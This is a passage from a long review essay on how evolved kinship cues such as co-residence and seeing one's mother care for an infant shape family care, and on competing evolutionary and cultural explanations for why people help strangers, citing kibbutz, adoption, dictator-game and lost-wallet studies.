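The simpler explanation, that people grow fond of whoever they live with, doesn't account for the disgust or for why the years don't matter to older siblings. Moral opposition to incest also rose only with years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex, although altruism rose with years spent with a sibling of either sex. The result for moral opposition may not be reliable, because *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports nearly the reverse, with an effect of years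 spent with a same-sex sibling and no comparable effect for the opposite sex.

Lieberman and colleagues concluded that years of living together predict people's feelings better than their beliefs about who is related to them. That is true of the sexual measures, but in the supplementary results, belief predicted altruism better. Among younger siblings, altruism had a partial correlation of 0.29 with belief about relatedness, controlling for years together, and only 0.12 with years together, controlling for belief. Years together still had some effect when they conflicted with belief. In 22 pairs where the older sibling was a step or adoptive one, people helped more if they had lived together longer (a correlation of 0.38). So what people know about their families seems to affect whom they help, alongside cues such as years together.

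### A Caribbean village and a Californian campus

If these cues explain why family care survives modern life, they should work similarly in very different surroundings. *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures* (Sznycer, De Smet et al., 2016) tested this with students in California, Hawaii, Belgium and Argentina, and with people in a remote coastal village on the island of Dominica. Most of the village's roughly 600 inhabitants grew food for themselves, around half the homes had electricity, and the people interviewed had 7.5 siblings on average.

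For one of the Californian samples, the results come to roughly this, leaving out a small term for fathers:

A = −0.70 + 0.05Y + 0.75M − 0.04MY

Without the maternal cue, the average altruism score is −0.45 after 5 years of living together and 0.05 after 15, where 0 is the sample average. With the cue, it is 0.10 after 5 years and 0.20 after 15. In Dominica, each year together added 0.04 to the score without the cue and practically nothing with it. The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for the age gap between siblings, which matters because a much younger sibling has had fewer years with you and also needs more help.

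Dominican villagers are an imperfect stand-in for prehistoric foragers, and all these studies relied on what people said they would do or had done. Still, electricity, universities and small families seem to make little difference to how the cues work. The cues also remain, because most city children still live with their mother and siblings for years and are at school for only part of the day. A small household has fewer siblings, but each provides the usual cues.

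Stepfamilies probably existed long before modern societies. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* (Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues, 2020) cites figures showing that among the Aka, a group of African foragers, 18% of children aged 11 to 15 live with their mother and a stepfather. Children born in the United States spend an average of 1.9 of their first 15 years living with a stepfather. If earlier foragers lived at all like the Aka, human family care evolved in families that included half-siblings and step-parents.

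### Unrelated children who grew up together

A system that relies on cues should also make mistakes. In 1891 the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an aversion to sex with each other, whether or not they are related. The best-known evidence for this *Westermarck effect* comes from kibbutzim, Israeli communes that used to raise children of the same age together in a separate house, where they ate, studied, bathed and slept.

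In the 1970s Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages of people from kibbutzim. PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance* reproduces his 1971 abstract, which reports no marriages within a peer group. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, puts the number at 14, or about 0.5%. Each peer group contained only a few of the people someone might marry, so such marriages would be rare even by chance. John Hartung reanalysed the data in 1985 and found that the rate was close to the chance level.

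Marriage is also a poor measure of attraction. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, interviewed 60 people who had grown up in kibbutzim. More than half remembered strong or moderate attraction to at least one member of their peer group, and almost nobody described aversion. Many had avoided acting on the attraction because a romance might disrupt the group. Shor also cites several earlier studies in which adults and peers discouraged marriages within the peer group, contrary to Shepher's assumption that kibbutzim welcomed them.

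Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel then surveyed 49 people from kibbutzim. As Shor describes the results, men were less attracted to women they had lived with for longer, but women were more attracted to men they had lived with for longer, the opposite of what Westermarck predicted. Participants also judged sex between siblings far more harshly than sex between classmates, although they had spent more of their childhood with classmates. Living together is hard to credit as the only cause of this difference. The incest taboo probably contributed, and a maternal cue may have too, since kibbutz mothers breastfed their babies for some months. Peers lacked that cue because a caregiver looked after them instead of one of their mothers.

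The Taiwanese evidence is stronger. In a *minor marriage*, a family adopted a young girl, raised her with their son and later had the two marry. In *Childhood Association and Sexual Attraction*, Wolf (1970) found from household records that women in these marriages had fewer children than women who married strangers, and were more likely to divorce or have affairs. His later work covered more than 14,000 marriages. According to Shor and Simchai, couples who first met on their wedding day had 25% more children than couples in minor marriages, who were 2.5 times as likely to divorce. Fertility was lowest when the girl was adopted before age three.

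Critics point out that minor marriages had low status and that adoptive families often treated the girls badly. Low status can't easily explain why the girl's age on arrival mattered, because all these marriages had low status. Bad treatment might explain it, since girls who arrived earlier endured more of it. Shor accepts that growing up together may reduce attraction even where families insist on the marriage, but he objects to calling this aversion, since most of the couples had children.

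Sexual attraction matters here only as a second sign of the kinship estimate. The kibbutz finding about helping is more relevant and less disputed. Sznycer and colleagues cite Lieberman and Lobel's work as evidence that unrelated children raised together also become more altruistic towards each other. If so, kibbutz life produced something like sibling loyalty between them.

### Half-siblings, stepsiblings and step-parents

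Half-siblings allow a cleaner test because they can be equally related to someone but provide very different cues. Half-siblings who share a mother usually grow up in the same home, while those who share a father often grow up apart. Both kinds have a relatedness of 1/4, compared with 1/2 for full siblings and 0 for stepsiblings.

Sznycer and colleagues found that people were about as altruistic towards younger half-siblings on their mother's side as towards younger full siblings, even though the half-siblings were half as closely related to them. They were much less altruistic towards younger half-siblings on their father's side, and treated them about the same as stepsiblings. Both results fit the maternal cue rather than relatedness, because at least 94% of people with a younger full sibling or maternal half-sibling had the cue, and nobody with a younger paternal half-sibling or stepsibling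 did.

The equivalent cue for fathers, seeing your father live with a newborn, had no detectable effect, possibly because fatherhood is less certain than motherhood. Sznycer and colleagues cite estimates that between 2% and 9% of men in foraging populations unknowingly raise another man's child. They also caution that some of their comparisons included too few people to detect a weak effect.

Gyuris and colleagues asked 196 people about their childhood relationships with full, half and stepsiblings. Closer relatedness went with better relationships, but only between siblings who had not lived together. This supports the idea that a shared home can substitute for shared genes, at least for half-siblings. The study is poor evidence about stepsiblings, because its breakdown of people who had lived with a sibling includes just two stepsiblings. *Genetic Relatedness, Emotional Closeness and Physical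 Aggression* likewise found no effect of relatedness on closeness after controlling for age differences. Both studies found more conflict between full siblings than between half-siblings, perhaps because full siblings compete for the attention of the same two parents.

Siblings who grew up apart lack the main cues of kinship, so it is less obvious why relatedness should matter between them. They usually know that they are related, and that may be enough. Some animals can also recognise unfamiliar relatives directly. Belding's ground squirrels that grow up together are equally unaggressive to each other later whether or not they are related, as one would expect if they mistake unrelated nestmates for kin. But sisters that grow up apart are also less aggressive to each other than unrelated females are, apparently because they smell alike. People may also use smell or facial resemblance to some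 extent.

Step-parents usually meet a child after infancy, so they miss the early months of care. The people Gyuris and colleagues questioned felt that parents had favoured their biological children. The most extreme evidence is about violence. In the 1980s Martin Daly and Margo Wilson reported that step-parents killed young children in their care at many times the rate of genetic parents. Hans Temrin and colleagues later found no such difference in Swedish records. Daly and Wilson replied that the comparison had ignored age, since stepchildren tend to be older and very young children are at most risk. More recently, Gavin Nobes and colleagues found in British data that stepfathers posed a greater risk, but the difference was far smaller than earlier estimates and shrank further when they allowed for the fathers' ages.

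Such killings are so rare that they indicate little about ordinary stepfamilies, and many of the men involved presumably had other problems. They fit a cue-based account and one based on relatedness equally well, because a stepchild lacks both the early cues and the shared genes. Distinguishing the two accounts requires a child who has the early cues but not the shared genes.

### A baby adopted at birth

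Suppose a couple with a four-year-old son adopt a girl and bring her home the day after she is born. She is genetically unrelated to all three of them, so if family care depended on relatedness itself, they would be indifferent to her.

An adopted newborn provides most of the cues that a biological child would. Her parents see her round face and large eyes, hear her cry, and hold her, feed her and live with her for the next eighteen years. Their son sees his mother looking after a baby. The girl learns who her parents are as any baby does, and then spends her childhood with an older brother. The missing cues are pregnancy and birth, with their hormones, family resemblance and, usually, breastfeeding. But virgin rats start to care for pups after several days of contact, even without the hormones of pregnancy, so these cues may make care start sooner without being essential to it. A cue-based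 system should therefore respond to her almost exactly as it would to a biological child.

The sibling surveys can't test this prediction for the son. Lieberman and colleagues counted the maternal cue as present only when both children had the same biological mother, so they would have scored the son as lacking it. Their study of altruism also had only seven pairs in which someone without the maternal cue reported on a younger stepsibling or adoptive sibling.

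The evidence about parents is better. In 2007 the sociologists Laura Hamilton, Simon Cheng and Brian Powell compared how much time, money and attention American parents gave their children, and found that adoptive couples gave at least as much as couples raising their biological children. Adoptive parents are a selected group, since they wanted a child enough to go through the process, agencies approved them, and many are well off. Even so, it would be surprising for them to give this much to unrelated children if parental care required a genetic tie. Step-parents are also unrelated to the children they raise, so the difference in care between step-parents and adoptive parents must come from something other than genetic relatedness, such as early contact or having chosen to become a parent.

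Fathers provide a related test because they never go through pregnancy or birth. Care by both parents is rare, and *Sex Biases in Patterns of Parental Investment* (2026) describes humans as a striking exception. Human fathers vary a great deal in how much care they give. *When parental care hurts* describes their care as higher than that of most other primates but dependent on context. We would expect this variation if contact with the baby were an important trigger for care, because cultures and couples differ in how much contact fathers have.

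In 2014 Eyal Abraham, Ruth Feldman and colleagues scanned the brains of 89 first-time parents as they watched videos of themselves with their babies. The group included mothers who did most of the care, fathers who helped them, and 48 gay fathers who were raising a baby without a mother. The amygdala responded about as strongly in the gay fathers as in the mothers, and more strongly than in the helping fathers. Like the helping fathers, the gay fathers also had strong activity in regions involved in understanding other people. Among all the fathers, those who spent more time on childcare had stronger connections between the amygdala and these regions.

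These results suggest that looking after a baby changes how a man's brain responds to it, even without pregnancy or a woman in the home. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to a role, so men who already responded strongly to babies may have chosen to do more of the care. A brain response also isn't care itself, so the more basic evidence is that babies with two fathers get looked after, in a kind of household that was presumably very rare or absent in the ancestral environment.

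### What remains of the objection

Family care persists where its cues persist, as expected if it depends on a cue-based circuit. When the cues don't match actual kinship, people make the expected mistakes. They treat maternal half-siblings like full siblings but are less attached to paternal half-siblings. Some of these mistakes, especially adoption, are among the best things about human families.

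The survival of family love in cities neither refutes nor supports the fine-tuning hypothesis. A circuit that rewards contact with babies and familiar people would keep working wherever both are present, whether it is crude or evolution had to set it precisely.

The objection still counts somewhat against the version of the hypothesis in which many short-term rewards are delicately balanced against each other. Modern life may have left the cues for family care mostly intact, but it has greatly changed the competing rewards. People now have abundant sugar, paid careers and constant entertainment, any of which could have upset such a balance. Some parents do neglect their children for work or drugs, but most don't, which suggests that family care can withstand quite large changes in the strength of other rewards.

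### Relatives people have never met, and children they never have

Cues can't explain everything people do for their families. A woman who learns from a DNA test that she has a half-brother in another country may cross an ocean to meet him, even though she has never lived with him or seen her mother hold him. She has only the test result and her concept of a brother, which she learned from her own brothers or other people's.

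Sznycer and colleagues give reasons to doubt that words are the main way people identify close relatives. "Aunt" can mean a parent's sister or an uncle's wife, and religious groups call unrelated members brothers. Mothers also have an evolutionary interest in getting half-siblings to treat each other as full siblings, so a child can't simply trust what it is told. But these are arguments about which cues selection should have favoured. In their own data, people's beliefs about relatedness still helped predict altruism towards older siblings after they controlled for years together. People can evidently come to care, through their world-model, about someone who has never triggered any of the inherited detectors. The kinship index doesn't explain how this happens, which is a question about learning.

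Unlike family care, fertility has moved away from what selection favoured. Hsueh reports in *A Profile of the Taiwanese Family* that Taiwan's fertility rate fell from 7 children per woman in the early 1950s to 2.1 in 1984, and to around 1 in this century. In the ancestral environment, people who wanted sex and cared for the resulting babies would have left descendants even if they didn't want any particular number of children. Contraception now lets people have sex without conceiving. Babies still cry and smile, which prompts their parents to care for them, but these cues are present only once a baby has been born.

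That explains why fertility can fall despite an inherited drive to care for babies. It doesn't explain why couples stop at one child rather than three, which presumably depends more on money, work and what their friends are doing. Having few children also doesn't mean caring less about them. *When parental care hurts* discusses overparenting, in which parents do so much for their children that it harms them, and suggests widening the definition of parental care to include behaviour that helped offspring in the past but no longer does.

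## Why people help strangers who cannot repay them

People give strangers directions, money and blood, even though a stranger provides almost none of the cues that mark someone as family, such as having grown up with the helper or been held by her mother as a baby. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of a traveller who tips at a restaurant she will never visit again. The law doesn't require the tip, the waiter isn't a relative, and nobody she knows is there to think better of her for it.

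In the *dictator game*, a laboratory version of this situation, one player receives real money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. Many players give something. Raihani and Bshary (2015) point out that the payoffs in such games make helping biologically altruistic, so natural selection works against it in these circumstances.

According to the *misfiring* hypothesis, also known as the mismatch hypothesis, inherited circuits that suited small groups respond to strangers as if they were neighbours. The *hedging* hypothesis is that people can rarely be sure they won't meet someone again, so a little generosity is a cheap bet on a valuable relationship. The cultural explanation is that people learn norms of helping, which spread because groups that hold them do well. The explanations lead to different predictions:

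| Explanation | When people should stop helping strangers | How much societies should differ |
|---|---|---|
| Misfiring | When the cues that trigger the circuit, such as a face or a voice, are missing | Not much |
| Hedging | When they are nearly certain that they will never meet again | As much as the chance and value of meeting again differ |
| Culture | When local norms don't call for help | Possibly a lot |

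### Circuits suited to small groups

*The Biological and Evolutionary Logic of Human Cooperation* (Burnham and Johnson, 2005) argues that cooperation with anonymous strangers is maladaptive and evolved through ordinary selection between individuals. When people lived in small groups, concern for whoever was around mostly benefited relatives and people who could return the favour, but in a city it also benefits strangers. Similarly, the taste for sugar that led our ancestors to ripe fruit now leads us to soft drinks.

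This hypothesis is attractive because it requires no special kind of selection. Something similar happens in families, where people treat maternal half-siblings like full siblings because the cues are the same.

Fehr and Henrich (2003), in *Is Strong Reciprocity a Maladaptation?*, dispute the claim that our ancestors rarely met strangers. The !Kung, foragers in the Kalahari, had long-term trading partnerships called *hxaro*. An average adult with grown children had about 24 partners and might walk 200 kilometres to visit one. Fehr and Henrich estimate that the average person travelled across at least 10,000 square kilometres to keep up these ties, and could easily meet over a thousand people there. During a drought in 1952, seven groups converged on one water hole that many of them had not used in living memory. Many Australian foragers had elaborate rituals for admitting strangers to a camp,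 and they usually killed strangers who did not perform them.

Ancestral humans probably met strangers, and misjudging one could be fatal. Recent foragers are an uncertain guide to the distant past, but Fehr and Henrich note that most recent foragers live in poor environments that farmers didn't want. Foragers in richer places lived in larger, denser societies and presumably met even more people they didn't know.

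People also adjust quickly to anonymity. In one set of experiments, players could contribute money to a shared pot and pay to punish those who didn't. They contributed about 95% of their money when they stayed in the same group, but 60–70% when they met new people each time. In another experiment, players accepted or rejected a stranger's proposed division of some money. When they learned that future partners would see their record, 82% immediately started to demand more. Fehr and Henrich also asked 120 people whether they had believed that they would keep meeting new partners and that nobody would learn who they were, and 96% said they had believed both.

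These results rule out a circuit that can't distinguish strangers from friends. They are weaker evidence against a circuit that responds less to strangers but still responds. Players who met new people each time still contributed more than half of their money, although fear of punishment must explain part of that.

Fehr and Henrich have an answer to this weaker version. Suppose that two people get 5 units each whenever both cooperate and 2 each when neither does, and that someone who cheats a cooperator gets 7. Suppose also that a person who has been cheated never cooperates with the cheat again. Then cooperation pays only if the chance of another meeting is greater than:

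p₀ = t / (c − d + t)

Here c is what each person gets when both cooperate, d is what each gets when neither does, and t is the extra amount a cheat gains. With these numbers, p₀ = 2 / (5 − 2 + 2) = 0.4. Our ancestors must have had some encounters with a chance above 0.4 and others with a chance below it, so selection should have favoured people who cheated when the chance was 0.3. Such people should have no trouble cheating when the chance is zero, as it is in an experiment.

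This argument shows what the best strategy would have been, but evolved circuits often fall short of it. For example, people may still want cake when they are full. How far short the circuits fall depends on how often our ancestors met strangers they would never see again and how much harm came from being too nice to them. The ethnographic evidence gives only a rough idea of either.

Fehr and Henrich also point out that other primates live in small groups, as our ancestors did, but don't mistakenly cooperate when zoos keep them in large groups. This is weak evidence against misfiring, because a species has to be kind to its neighbours before it can extend that kindness to strangers by mistake. Chimpanzees may not be kind enough to their neighbours for this to happen, since they did little to help each other in the food-delivery experiments of Judith Burkart and colleagues.

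### Ignored victims and pitied teddy bears

If inherited reward responds to cues, people should sometimes feel nothing for someone who is suffering and sometimes feel sorry for an object that can't suffer. The simplest version of the misfiring hypothesis, in which people treat every stranger as a neighbour, predicts only the second kind of error. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes argues that his proposed sympathy circuit produces both.

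One of his examples of too little sympathy is indifference to the suffering of slaves. In his theory, a slaveholder who regards a slave as unimportant will have low arousal and so feel little. If he regards the slave as an enemy, he may even enjoy the suffering. If he convinces himself that the slave is content, he perceives no suffering for the circuit to respond to. He may also think of the slave as a sort of machine. Then the social attention reflex doesn't fire, so the circuit never starts.

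Byrnes thinks people have a motive to make these errors, because sympathy with someone who is suffering is unpleasant. In his theory, the same circuit that makes people want to help also gives them a reason to decide that the victim is dangerous, not really a person, or fine, since either response would end the unpleasant feeling.

People can also make the opposite error and feel concern for something that has no feelings, such as a teddy bear. The bear's face and eyes may be enough to trigger the inherited detectors for other people, but the circuit also depends on a belief about what the bear feels. An adult may feel a pang when she sees a bear in a puddle, but she won't give up much to help it because she doesn't believe it is cold, though a small child might. Byrnes's real-life example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA. Byrnes takes no position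 on whether insects are sentient, but he adds that if they are not, people who campaign for their welfare are making the same kind of error.

Sympathy can also lead to mistakes even when it is directed at the right person. Someone who assumes that everybody shares her tastes may give a friend what she would enjoy, rather than what the friend would. Someone who badly wants to comfort a person may harm someone else in doing so, or may comfort that person now in a way that harms him later.

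All these errors fit a reward that responds to cues, but most fit other theories too. Slaveholding societies taught their members to look down on slaves, so culture could explain the indifference just as well. Byrnes's theory also allows so many causes of indifference that at least one will fit almost any case. A stricter test would change a cue without changing what people believe.

Researchers have tested whether pictures of eyes make people more generous. A picture can't see anyone, so if it has this effect, it presumably triggers a response that evolved for real observers. Some early experiments found the effect, but two meta-analyses by Stefanie Northover and colleagues in 2017 found no reliable increase in generosity. That counts against the idea that people give to strangers because a crude mechanism for detecting observers responds even when nobody is watching. Misfiring sympathy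 remains a possible explanation, since a picture of eyes gives no sign that anyone needs help.

### A cheap bet on meeting again

Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011) point out in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity* that as long as two people are alive, neither can be certain they won't meet again. A person deciding whether to help can therefore make two errors. She can help someone she never meets again and waste one favour, or refuse someone she does meet again and possibly lose years of mutual help.

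Suppose that helping costs 1, and that a continuing relationship is worth 10 to her but will begin only if she helps now. If p is the chance of meeting again, then on average helping gains her:

10p − 1

Suppose a person loses 1 unit by doing a stranger a favour, and gains 10 if they meet again and form a relationship. Helping then benefits her on average whenever the chance of meeting again is greater than 0.1. Suppose also that she has 100 encounters in which she is 80% sure she won't see the other person again, and she is right 80% of the time. If she always helps, she loses 100 units and gains 20 relationships worth 200 in total, so she ends up 100 units better off than if she had always refused. The other 80 favours bring her nothing, and an observer who saw only those might conclude that she was irrationally kind.

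Delton and Krasnow (2014) give the example of someone who declines to share a taxi with a stranger at an airport because he assumes they will never meet again. The stranger turns out to be the head of the department where he is about to interview for a job.

Delton and colleagues tested the idea in simulations. Each generation had 500 agents, in pairs that would meet either once or repeatedly. The agents didn't know which, but each saw a number that tended to be higher in pairs that would meet again. The ranges overlapped, so an agent could guess wrong. An agent could either never cooperate or play *tit-for-tat*, cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. The more successful agents had more offspring, and each simulation ran for 10,000 generations.

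In one set of simulations, the agents drew the best possible conclusion from the number, and selection acted on how often they cooperated even after concluding that they would meet only once. In another set, they always acted on their conclusion, and selection acted on how much evidence they needed before concluding that they wouldn't meet again. Both kinds of agent evolved to cooperate despite evidence that they were meeting only once.

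In both the hedging and misfiring explanations, generosity to strangers is a side effect of dealing with people one knows. But in the hedging explanation, the benefits of being generous outweigh the losses from helping people who never return the favour. Selection could therefore have favoured some generosity even if our ancestors often met people they would never see again, so the evidence about foragers is less of a problem for hedging than for misfiring.

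Fehr and Henrich think that an ancestor would still have made a serious mistake by treating every unfamiliar person as a possible partner, because some of those people came to raid, steal and kill. Suppose, in the example, that being friendly to a stranger also carries a 5% risk of losing 20. The expected loss from helping rises from 1 to 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2, so p, the chance of meeting again, must exceed 0.2. At a 50% risk, the expected loss is 11, which exceeds the benefit of 10, so helping isn't worth it even if the two are certain to meet again.

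Zimmermann and Efferson (2017), in *One-shot reciprocity under error management is unbiased and fragile*, made the model precise and found that selection led to the same behaviour as unbiased rational calculation. The woman who helps when p is 0.2 isn't biased towards kindness, because helping is her best bet. But then she should refuse when she knows that p is zero, and players in anonymous experiments say they know this. Explaining their generosity requires some process in the brain that still responds as if another meeting were possible when the person believes it is not. An inherited reward for helping could have that effect, but it would be an addition to the model.

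The result also depends on whether agents can adjust their behaviour. Delton's agents could not do so after learning that a relationship would continue. If people can refuse at first and make up for it later, they lose much less by refusing mistakenly. If they lose 2 of the 10 units instead of all 10, for example, helping at the first meeting is worthwhile only if p is greater than 1/2. Zimmermann and Efferson found that generosity in single meetings doesn't reliably evolve when agents can adjust in this way. In *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, Zefferman (2013) instead relaxed the requirement that agents who cooperate must play tit-for-tat, and generosity didn't reliably evolve then either.

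### Repeated meetings and competition between groups

Real people can also give a little or a lot, whereas tit-for-tat players either cooperate or don't. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) modelled partners who choose how much to give. They found that repeated meetings don't reliably produce cooperation between such partners, because of a strategy they call *ambiguous reciprocity*, which roughly means returning more than a stingy partner gave but less than a generous one did.

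A generous person can attract partners but fail to keep them generous by responding too weakly to how much they give. Suppose that every unit someone gives is worth 2 to the person who receives it, and that Ann always responds to a gift of x by giving 2 + 0.4x. If Ben gives her 5, she gives him 4. If he gives her 4, she gives him 3.6. Each time Ben gives 1 less, he saves 1 and loses only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so he does best by giving nothing.

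Competition between groups didn't reliably produce cooperation either. Groups in the model quickly became very similar, so it mattered little which one won. Even when groups differed, cooperative ones might end up competing mainly with each other. But the two processes were far more effective together than alone, because group competition limited the spread of ambiguous reciprocity.

Agents in the combined model often evolved to cooperate with members of their own group and not with outsiders. Efferson and colleagues then ran an experiment in Papua New Guinea. Participants received five units of local currency and could pass money to partners from their own group or another, and they behaved as the combined model predicted. Efferson said in a University of Zurich statement that cooperation based on repeated meetings is fragile, and that group competition stabilises it but makes people less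 cooperative towards outsiders.

This may be the best available model of why people help strangers in their own community. It makes help for foreigners harder to explain, because the selection that favours helping one's own group works against helping outsiders. The experiment also can't show whether the players' habits came from genes, since people in Papua New Guinea learn from childhood how to treat their own group and others.

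### What people give in different societies

*Culture-Gene Coevolution* argues that standard evolutionary theories fail to explain cooperation among hundreds or thousands of unrelated people who meet only briefly. If norms explain this cooperation, generosity to strangers should vary with local norms. In 2010 Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported results from dictator games and similar games in 15 societies, including foragers, herders, farmers and wage earners. The amount at stake was about a day's local pay.

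Hadza foragers in Tanzania gave an average of 26% in the dictator game, and Americans in rural Missouri gave 47%. People tended to give more where households bought more of their food instead of growing, hunting or gathering it. They also tended to give more if they belonged to a world religion such as Islam or Christianity. The predicted gift was about 23 percentage points higher in a society that buys all its food and has a world religion than in one that buys no food and has a local religion.

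These results fit poorly with the misfiring hypothesis. If people give because they mistake strangers for neighbours, the Hadza should be at least as generous as Missourians, since they live in small camps where nearly everyone knows everyone else. But no society's average was close to zero, so there could be a widespread tendency to share, which culture strengthens or weakens.

The results don't establish that group competition spread the norms. Price (2008) reviewed a book about an earlier round of these games in 15 small-scale societies and found the data useful but the case for group selection unconvincing. Hedging could also explain some of the variation. A shopkeeper has more to gain from a stranger than a subsistence farmer does, and may bring the habit of being kind to strangers into the game.

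A game with a visiting researcher is an odd situation, so evidence from ordinary life helps. Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) handed in more than 17,000 "lost" wallets at hotels, banks and other public places in 40 countries. Employees emailed the owners of 40% of the wallets that held no money and 51% of those that held about $13. In three countries, the researchers also left the key out of some wallets. Employees were more likely to contact the owner when there was a key, which is valuable to the owner but useless to a thief. This suggests that some of them cared about the owner's loss as well as about not being thieves.

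The proportion who sent an email ranged from under 20% in China to over 70% in Switzerland. But when researchers repeated the experiment in China in 2023, they found that most employees had kept the wallet safe for its owner to collect, even if they hadn't sent an email. A test of honesty designed in one society can therefore miss a strong norm of helping strangers in another.

The 2025 *World Happiness Report* compared actual rates of wallet return with expectations in a worldwide poll and found that people greatly underestimate how likely a stranger is to return their lost wallet. Many people who return a wallet therefore probably don't expect others to do the same for them, which makes it less likely that they are consciously helping in order to benefit from a system of mutual help.

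### How norms could change genes

In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared how much neighbouring countries differ in culture and in genes. They measured culture with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions about their beliefs and values. On average, differences between neighbouring countries accounted for 8% of the cultural variation but only about 0.5% of the genetic variation.

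Altruism can spread through group competition when F × B > C, where F is the share of variation that lies between groups, B is the group's gain and C is the altruist's loss. For cultural variation, F is 0.08, so the group has to gain more than 12.5 times what the altruist loses. For genetic variation, F is 0.0053, so it has to gain more than about 189 times as much. Migration explains most of the difference. When a family moves to another country, its genes mix with the local ones, but its children mostly learn to behave like their neighbours.

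These numbers come from modern nations, which have schools and mass media and are much larger than bands of foragers. Genetic differences between small groups can be greater, as in the estimates Samuel Bowles used for foraging peoples. A survey answer about trust is also very different from a norm that makes someone risk her life. But the comparison supports the general point that groups can stay culturally different despite a lot of migration.

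The philosopher Michael Vlerick thinks that competition between groups selected for norms, and that these norms then changed which genes succeeded, a process called *gene-culture coevolution*. In small societies, someone who breaks a norm may first face gossip and ridicule. If he persists, others refuse to trade with him or marry into his family, and in the worst cases banish or kill him. People who found it easy to follow norms would therefore have left more children, even if selection did not favour whole groups of genetic altruists. Vlerick compares this to domestication, in which people breed the more docile animals. The silver foxes bred this way are evidence that such selection can work quickly.

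This process directly favours following norms, and it favours kindness only where the norms require it. People whose neighbours admired successful raids would have had strong reason to become eager raiders. The theory therefore explains loyalty to one's own community better than it explains donations to people on another continent.

Vlerick accepts this, and concludes that evolved dispositions explain only part of why people help strangers. He thinks conscious reasoning explains the rest. His main example is donating blood. Nobody scolds people who don't give blood, and appeals for donors typically offer an argument, such as that a donation can save a life. Even when people help because a norm requires it, someone usually had to argue for that norm before others accepted it. Vlerick also cites a study that found more altruistic behaviour among better-educated people, though they tend to have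 many other advantages that might explain the difference. He thinks reasoning can lead people to help only if it can appeal to something they already have, such as empathy or a sense of fairness.

He also argues against the misfiring hypothesis. He thinks modern life has not fooled Westerners who give money to famine victims in Africa, because they know they are helping outsiders. But people who eat cake also know that it isn't fruit, and their taste for sugar still explains why they like it. Similarly, a donor can know whom she is helping and still be moved by a feeling that evolved for helping someone else.

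### Stich's doubt about an evolutionary explanation

Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, goes further than Vlerick. He suggests that caring about other people's welfare for its own sake might be common in some cultures and rare or absent in others. If so, biology alone could not explain it, just as biology alone could not explain a taste for spicy food.

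Stich starts from Daniel Batson's experiments on whether psychological altruism exists. In one from 1981, students watched a woman called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks and could offer to take her place. Some had to keep watching if they refused, while others could soon leave. People who only want to end their own distress should refuse when leaving is easy. Among students who could leave, 18% of those who had read that Elaine's interests and values were unlike their own offered to help, compared with 91% of those who had read that she was like them.

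Each of these groups had only 11 people, but Batson and his colleagues later ran dozens of experiments that tried to rule out selfish motives. Stich is not entirely convinced that they succeeded, but he accepts it for the sake of argument and points out that nearly all of the participants were American college students. Henrich and two colleagues call societies like theirs *WEIRD*, meaning Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. People from these societies are often unusual in psychological studies.

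To explain how altruism could vary between communities, Stich describes a girl, Emma, who obeys her community's norms because she thinks God will punish her if she doesn't. As an adult she no longer believes this, but she still wants to obey some of the norms for their own sake. The philosopher Chandra Sripada has proposed that people evolved a mechanism that produces such desires, because they benefit from behaving as their neighbours do. If Emma's community has a norm of helping travellers, she will grow up wanting to help them as an end in itself, while a girl with the same genes in another community may not.

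This argument has a gap, because Emma could want to obey a norm for its own sake without wanting anything for the traveller's sake. If the norm changed, someone who only wanted to obey it would stop helping, while someone who cared about travellers would be upset. Norms might well lead people to care about travellers, since someone who spends years helping them has many chances to see how they feel. But that would take something more than Sripada's mechanism, and sympathy is an obvious candidate.

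Stich claims only that psychological altruism might lack a purely evolutionary explanation. He accepts that some kinds, such as parents' concern for their children, may be innate, and that evolution produced the ability to learn norms. The cross-cultural games can't show whether he is right, because they measure how much people give, not why. To test his suggestion, researchers would have to run experiments like Batson's in many societies.

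### Whether norms work through inherited reward

People can know a norm without wanting to follow it. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked prisoners to separate acts that would be wrong even if no rule forbade them from acts that are wrong only by convention. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores did about as well as the others. They had apparently learned what their culture considers wrong, but this knowledge hadn't affected their behaviour in the usual way. Following norms therefore takes more than learning them, and whatever else most people have may well be inherited.

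In a simulation by Mohamed and colleagues, the agents that cleaned a river likewise needed an added preference about how others were doing. People can learn from their culture whom to help and when, but something in them has to make helping matter.

In Byrnes's theory, the wish for approval motivates much of the help people give to strangers who cannot repay them. That wish could be equally strong in a Hadza forager and a Missourian but lead them to give different amounts, because their cultures praise different things. This would also explain how people with such similar brains can practice both charity and slavery.

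Byrnes thinks that sympathy and the wish for approval can both lead someone to return a favour. If Alice helps Bob, he may come to see her as a friend, so that her happiness becomes rewarding to him. Or he may find it painful to imagine her regretting that she helped him. In anonymous games like those Fehr and Henrich describe, 40% to 60% of players typically repay a partner who has trusted them, although they could keep the money without consequences. Either feeling could explain this, because the partner's kindness and possible disappointment are easy to imagine even if the two will never meet.

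A reader objected that people feel guilty, and sometimes even punish themselves, over things they are sure nobody will discover. Byrnes answered that people learn from experience that anger fades once the person who caused it has suffered enough, so making themselves suffer comes to seem like a way to regain the victim's good opinion. He described this and some of his other answers in the discussion as early, low-confidence ideas. The reader complained, fairly, that Byrnes seemed to be adding parts to the theory as he went.

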